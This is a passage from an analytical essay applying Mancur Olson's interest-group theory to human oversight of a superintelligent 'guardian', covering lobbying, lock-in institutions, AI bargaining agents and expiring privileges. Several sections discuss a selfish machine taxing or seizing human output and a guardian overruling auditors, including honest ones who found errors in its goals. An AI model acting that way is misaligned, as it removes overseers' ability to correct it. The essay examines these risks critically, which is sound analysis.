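Olson's later work gives a reason to doubt the premise. In the 1920s, Chinese warlords taxed the people in their territories heavily and pocketed much of the money. Yet most people under one of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently much preferred him to a roving bandit called White Wolf. Olson argued that a bandit passing through takes everything because he gains nothing from what he leaves behind. A warlord who stays and keeps other thieves out collects more over time if he takes only part of each harvest, because people who keep the rest have a reason to plant again. He will also pay for public goods if they raise his takings enough. Höijer (2004), in *Theft by Bandits and Taxation by Kings*, criticised this as a theory of how states formed, but the incentive could exist whatever their history.

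McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned the reasoning into a formal model. A simplified version shows how it works. Suppose that a tax at rate *t* shrinks output to 1 − *t* of its untaxed level. A ruler who lives entirely on taxes collects *t*(1 − *t*), which is highest when *t* is one half. A ruling group whose members also earn a share *F* of market income keeps its after-tax earnings as well as the tax, so it receives

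(*t* + *F*(1 − *t*))(1 − *t*).

It does best with a tax of (1 − 2*F*)/(2 − 2*F*), or with no tax if *F* is one half or more.

| Ruling group's share of market income | Tax it takes for itself | Output, compared with no tax |
|---|---|---|
| None (an autocrat) | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 33 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 17 per cent | 83 per cent |
| 50 per cent or more | None | 100 per cent |

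The table leaves out taxes that pay for public goods. An autocrat who takes half of national income spends on those until his last dollar raises national income by two dollars, since he gets only one of them back. McGuire and Olson called a group broad enough to take nothing for itself "super-encompassing", and proved that it also provides an ideal level of public goods. (The threshold of one half comes from the simplified tax response and would differ in a real economy.)

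An autocrat like this would be a dangerous enemy for a lobby. In the earlier example, a privilege gives a group 2 and costs society 100. It would cost him 50, and the group could offer him at most 2, so he would refuse. He would sell only privileges that cost society less than twice what they brought the group. If he expected to lose power soon, however, he would gain by seizing whatever he could, like the bandit.

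Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applied the model to a machine that cares nothing for people and wants what they produce. Suppose it can seize everything once for a gain of *S*, after which discouraged people produce so little that it gets only *s* a year. Or it can tax them for *T* every year. If it values next year's gains at a fraction δ of this year's, it taxes as long as

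δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With *S* at 100, *T* at 30 and *s* at 5, it taxes if δ is above about 0.74. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to tax, because a mind with backups has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future.

Thompson also considered other situations. If people can punish theft, the machine trades with them. If they can flee to a rival machine, it takes less so that they stay. If it has only one chance to take anything, people can produce just enough to live on until it pays them in advance. He concluded that the worst outcome happens only if enforcement, exit and patience all fail. People under a selfish guardian would be unable to punish it and have nowhere to go, so they would depend heavily on its patience. They would also need to produce something worth taxing. Thompson argued that even a machine that is better at everything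 might leave some work to people and spend its own time on harder problems. But people use land and energy that the machine could use instead, and their output might be worth less to it than those resources.

The greater difficulty is that both models describe a self-interested ruler. An aligned guardian would take no tax and would want whatever its principals specified, so any encompassing interest has to come from them. Suppose the principals are a council of twelve people on average incomes in a world of ten billion, who together earn about a billionth of the world's income. If the signers offered them a favour in return for a privilege, the council would gain unless the world lost more than 800 million times what the favour was worth. If the principals were all of humanity, they would lose from any privilege that did more harm than good, but ten billion people can instruct a machine only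 through representatives and staff.

*Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance* (McGuire 2015) places perfectly benevolent and perfectly selfish rulers at opposite ends of a single scale, with real democracies in between. McGuire says he left out conflicts and compromises within the government, but an oversight apparatus would consist largely of these. An obedient machine would also lack a selfish ruler's personal reason to clear out the lobbyists.

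### What an aligned guardian could refuse

If the guardian worked out that the signers' apprenticeship rule exists mainly to keep their numbers down, its response would depend on what its founders built it to serve.

An obedient guardian follows the oversight apparatus's instructions. It would answer truthfully if the council asked about the rule, and the founders could require it to publish an estimate of what every privilege costs, which would expose the obscure ones. But a council friendly with the signers could order it to stop publishing, and it would comply. It would then enforce the privilege better than any human inspector could, because it would notice every unlicensed checker.

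A public guardian serves all of humanity and treats the council's instructions as only one piece of evidence about what people want. It could refuse to enforce the apprenticeship rule, or dissolve the association. However, the signers won their rule lawfully from a council that people had chosen. To set the rule aside, the guardian would have to overrule human politics on its own judgment that the council no longer represented the public. Most people might agree with the guardian about the signers. But people sincerely disagree about how much caution is worthwhile, and some who earn nothing from the rule would side with the signers.

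A guardian that can overrule captured overseers can also overrule honest ones. The signers exist in case the guardian is wrong. If its goals contained a subtle error, the auditors who noticed would seem obstructive to it, and it might sincerely conclude that a lobby had captured them. Suppose the auditors are protecting their fees in 99 of every 100 disputes and have found a real error in the other one. A guardian that wins every dispute would save the fees in the 99 cases but would also override the one valid objection. Even if it were right about the auditors' motives, it might destroy something useful by dissolving their association, as Japan's shogunate seems to have done when it banned the merchant guilds in 1841.

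The founders might let the guardian suspend a suspicious rule and put the question to a public vote. People would still make the decision, but whoever worded the question and supplied the background information would have a great deal of influence over it, and a superintelligence would be extremely good at both.

A constitutional guardian enforces rules that its founders fixed at the start. The philosopher William MacAskill describes how one might work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how events this century could shape the very long-term future. Its designers would build an AI that understood a constitution and aimed to enforce it. They would give the AI the means to do so, for example by making all police and military machines obey the constitution, and store copies of the AI in several places. As the working systems learned and changed, the designers' successors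 could reload the original to check that the newer versions still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. If the constitution forbade any cap on the number of qualified auditors, no amount of lobbying over the years would get the enforcer to allow one.

Rules against privilege are hard to write, though. A ban on caps would not explicitly cover an apprenticeship rule with the same effect. An AI that understood the ban's purpose could strike down that rule too, but the more freely it interpreted the text, the more it would resemble the public guardian, with the same power over human decisions. The constitution also has to be written at the beginning, and on Olson's account small groups organise first, while broad ones may take decades. AI developers and their contractors would probably be lobbying the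 drafters before most of the public knew a constitution was being written.

### Cheap bargaining for everyone

The first of Olson's nine implications is that no country will have all its groups equally well organised, so none will reach the best outcome through bargaining among them all. Much of the rest of the theory depends on this, and capable AI might change it.

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost little, a polluter and its neighbour could strike a deal that left both better off, without any regulation. In practice it costs too much to find everyone affected, agree on terms and enforce them. Seb Krier's 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* argues that AI agents could remove most of this cost. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has a software agent that acts on their preferences and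 negotiates with millions of other agents. A delivery truck's agent would receive the price that residents charged for diesel fumes on their street, and would pay it or choose another route. If a factory wanted to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and set one price for all of them.

Ten billion such agents could do the reading that voters now sensibly avoid. They could go through the council's minutes, notice the signers' fee and each give a hundredth of a cent to a campaign against it, which would raise $1 million. Some free-riding would remain, because an agent that cared only about its owner's money would let the others pay. But when the contribution is this small, even a faint sense of fairness is enough to make an agent pay.

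The signers would have agents too, but they would gain less from them, since 250 people who already share an association can easily find one another. Suppose AI cut the cost of organising a broad group from $100 million to $100,000, and of organising a narrow one from $100,000 to $100. The narrow groups that mattered most would already exist, while many broad ones would form for the first time. But thousands of tiny coalitions once thought not worth organising would also form, and their demands would crowd the council's agenda. Agents could also help a cartel by spotting within seconds a member who had cut his price.

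Campaigning against a privilege would often work better than buying it out. The signers' extra $22.5 million is mostly a transfer, so the public would have to pay them about as much as it saved. A buyout makes more sense when a privilege does far more harm than it earns its holders, as with the limit of 40 findings per signer, which leaves dangers in a queue. Even then, groups that learned the public would pay to remove privileges would have a reason to acquire more.

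One objection Krier discusses is that rich people might have better agents. He replies that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's, and suggests public vouchers so that everybody can afford a basic agent. The phone comparison is not very reassuring, because a phone works equally well whatever phone the other person has, whereas a negotiator benefits from being slightly better than the opponent. *The Coasean Singularity*, an economics chapter on AI agents in digital markets, adds that it also matters whether the agents work within platforms or across them. If all the bargaining ran through a single platform, its operator could influence whose agents met, and groups would lobby the operator.

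A reader commenting on Krier's essay points out that some friction is useful. AI has made it easy to send a tailored résumé to every employer, so a tailored résumé is now weaker evidence that the applicant wants the job. A council that received ten billion automatic complaints might have the same trouble telling which ones people cared about.

Deals with the powerful are also hard to enforce. Krier cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that rulers cannot credibly promise not to exploit their power later, since no outsider can hold them to it. A guardian could in principle be that outsider. If the council promised to end the apprenticeship rule in return for some concession, the guardian could enforce the promise against the council. An obedient guardian could not do this, because the council would tell it to ignore the agreement.

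Krier himself states the most serious limit, which is that bargaining can put a price on noise or a blocked view but not on a risk to civilisation. He leaves such risks to the state, and he doesn't want everyone's agents to micromanage nuclear safety protocols. Checking a guardian's reasoning is much more like nuclear safety than like noise. Easier bargaining would therefore weaken the coalitions around permits and fees the most, and those in the technical core of the audit the least, because outsiders understand that work least and narrow groups have the most room to act there.

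### Institutions that need not decay

Unlike the officers of an interest group, an AI system need not have a career or pension to protect, so an office run by AI systems could in principle close as soon as its purpose ended. It could also avoid the gradual loss of purpose that human organisations suffer as their staff turn over.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the fullest case for this in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argue that AI of roughly human ability would make it possible, with enough investment, to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any goal for millions of years. Their examples include doing what a particular group of people would have wanted, keeping future decisions democratic, and enforcing a ban on certain weapons. These correspond loosely to the obedient, public and constitutional guardians.

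Such an institution would store its goal as a digital mind, so that people could question it about cases its founders never imagined. Stored data can become corrupted, but the institution can keep several copies and use the version that most of them share. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in 10,000, and the majority of nine about once in 80 million. The copies have to be far apart, because a meteor would destroy every copy in one building.

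The goal might still drift as the systems learned about a changing world, because in a mind like a human one, new experience can alter values as well as beliefs. To prevent this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind for each important decision. It could also brief several copies differently and compare their answers. Less-experienced systems would supervise and test those that needed long experience for their work. Finnveden and colleagues were less certain about this than about storage, but thought it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid.

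They also attributed the fall of past governments to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favoured new values, and rebellion. A world government would face no foreign intervention, and its AI systems would not age. A new technology would be unlikely to let a weaker group overtake a government that was already dominant. Coups often succeed because soldiers join them or stand aside, and loyal machines would do neither. It is unclear how much some of these causes mattered, since one analysis they cited found that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged.

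Several items on this list also clear away coalitions in Olson's theory, so an institution that removed them would preserve its privileges along with its purpose. Suppose the signers had got their apprenticeship rule into the licensing code before the founders copied the code to a hundred sites. All the copies would agree, and if a later reformer deleted the rule from one, the error correction would put it back. Majority voting among copies protects against accidental changes, but it cannot detect a mistake in the original.

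Finnveden and colleagues mainly argued that such stability is feasible and did not claim that people would choose it. They thought it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that its founders endorsed, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. That is probably the best version of the design, but every lobby would know where to concentrate its efforts, because a group that controlled the voting rules would have nothing else to fear.

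MacAskill also warns that power that is secure only for a while can become permanent, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are very likely to hold power for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure 40 more.

He was writing about political leaders, but a licensing body could do something similar. Suppose the signers' monopoly has a 20 per cent chance of ending in its first term. If that chance stayed the same every term, the monopoly would have about an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten terms. If the signers instead used each term to halve the chance of losing the monopoly in the next, they would have about a 65 per cent chance of keeping it forever.

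### What stays scarce when everyone is rich

Great wealth would weaken the motive to lobby only if the privileges stayed the same size. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, as economists often assume, an extra $90,000 a year is worth about seventy times as much to a signer who otherwise earns $100,000 as to one who otherwise earns $10 million. But the privilege would probably grow with the economy. If the signers' fee rose in proportion to other incomes, the privilege would still nearly double what they earned, and they would want to keep it as much as before.

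Wealth would also make the victims more tolerant. People who barely notice losing a quarter of a cent today would notice it even less if they were a hundred times richer. Finnveden and colleagues make the related point that permanent stability becomes more tempting if everyone can still live extremely well.

Some prizes, such as status and authority, would not grow at all. Olson observed that autocrats cost their societies so much mainly because they wanted military power, international prestige and larger domains, not because of their palaces or even Imelda Marcos's three thousand pairs of shoes. A guardian's council would have a fixed number of seats, and nobody can rise in rank unless someone else falls. People can gain status or authority only by taking it from others, so these prizes fit Olson's theory better than money does.

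Permission to settle other star systems might be the largest prize. MacAskill suggests that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could hold them indefinitely. The world might give them to whoever arrived first, auction them to whoever was richest at the time, or follow a principled procedure that turned out to be misguided. Even if defence were not so easy, a guardian that kept the peace would protect the owners, so a group that influenced the original allocation would never need to lobby again.

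### Making privileges harder to keep

Olson's theory suggests several ways to design an oversight apparatus so that privileges are harder to win or keep. The three below do not require the guardian to decide which overseers are corrupt.

The founders could make the overseers answer to as broad a public as possible. A body that acted for everyone would refuse any privilege that did the world more harm than good. One worldwide election for the whole council would probably come closer to this than seats for separate professions or many small parties, each with its own narrow following. But few voters would take an interest in the rules on countersigning, so candidates would learn about them mostly from those who did, especially the signers. An elected council might also pass the subject to a specialist committee with narrower loyalties. Choosing overseers by lot for short terms would make it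 harder for a lobby to cultivate them in advance, but they would need someone to explain the work to them, and the signers would readily do so because they have a stake in the rules.

Another remedy is to keep several jurisdictions under one guardian. In Thompson's model, even a machine that nobody can punish takes less when people can leave for a rival's territory. A single guardian has no rival, but it could keep the peace among regions that each licensed their own auditors. If one region paid ten times as much as its neighbours for a countersignature, some residents might notice and move. Airline passengers in Texas were once able to see a price difference in the same way.

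This would work fairly well for fees and permits, whose effects are mostly local. It would work badly for checking the guardian, because every region benefits when any one of them finds an error. By the share condition, one of twenty equal regions would pay for a check on its own only if the check was worth more than twenty times its cost to all the regions combined. The founders would have to fund those checks jointly, which would bring back a worldwide body that coalitions could capture. Auditors who disliked the competition would also ask for harmonised standards. They could reasonably argue that a guardian's mistakes cross borders, but identical rules everywhere would end the comparison between regions. The regional governments might also agree to make moving difficult, much as rival machines in Thompson's model might collude and leave people with nowhere to go.

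Privileges could also expire unless the council renewed them. Their holders would then have to organise to keep them, whereas a privilege without an end date lasts until somebody organises to repeal it. Suppose the council grants two privileges a year, each for ten years, and renews a proportion *p* of those that expire. The average number in force is then 20/(1 − *p*), which is 40 if the council renews half of them, 200 if it renews nine in ten, and 2,000 if it renews 99 in a hundred.

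Expiry dates therefore achieve little once renewal becomes a formality, and lobbies would work to make it one. The signers would attend every hearing on their own rule, and almost nobody else would. The number of hearings would grow with the number of privileges, from four a year with 40 privileges to 200 a year with 2,000, and a busy council would start to approve renewals in batches. Council members might come to like the system, because anyone with a privilege about to expire would have a reason to do them favours.

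A fee could make renewal less automatic. Krier suggests one for people who demand absurd prices before they will let a building go ahead. Someone who claims that their property is worth $10 million would have to pay a regular tax on that figure. The signers could likewise be required to state what their apprenticeship rule was worth to them and pay a tenth of that amount every year. Economists call the full version of this scheme a Harberger tax. It also lets anybody buy the asset at the stated price, so an owner who understates the value to save tax risks losing the asset. The public could then buy the rule and abolish it. The signers' best response would be to have the council class their rule as a safety measure, which would exempt it from both the fee and the expiry date.

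The council would find that request hard to refuse, because some of the rules really would be safety measures. If the council had too much business to renew the duty to countersign before it expired, nobody would be checking the guardian's findings. The founders could prevent this by making the duty to check permanent and putting expiry dates only on the limits on who may do it. A constitutional guardian could enforce those dates without judging anyone's motives.

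The council would still need evidence at each renewal. The test with planted flaws would provide some, but the guardian should not run it, because the guardian would be grading the people who are supposed to check it. The signers should not run it either. Testers with no ties to the guardian or the signers would have to do the testing, and after a few decades they might form their own association.
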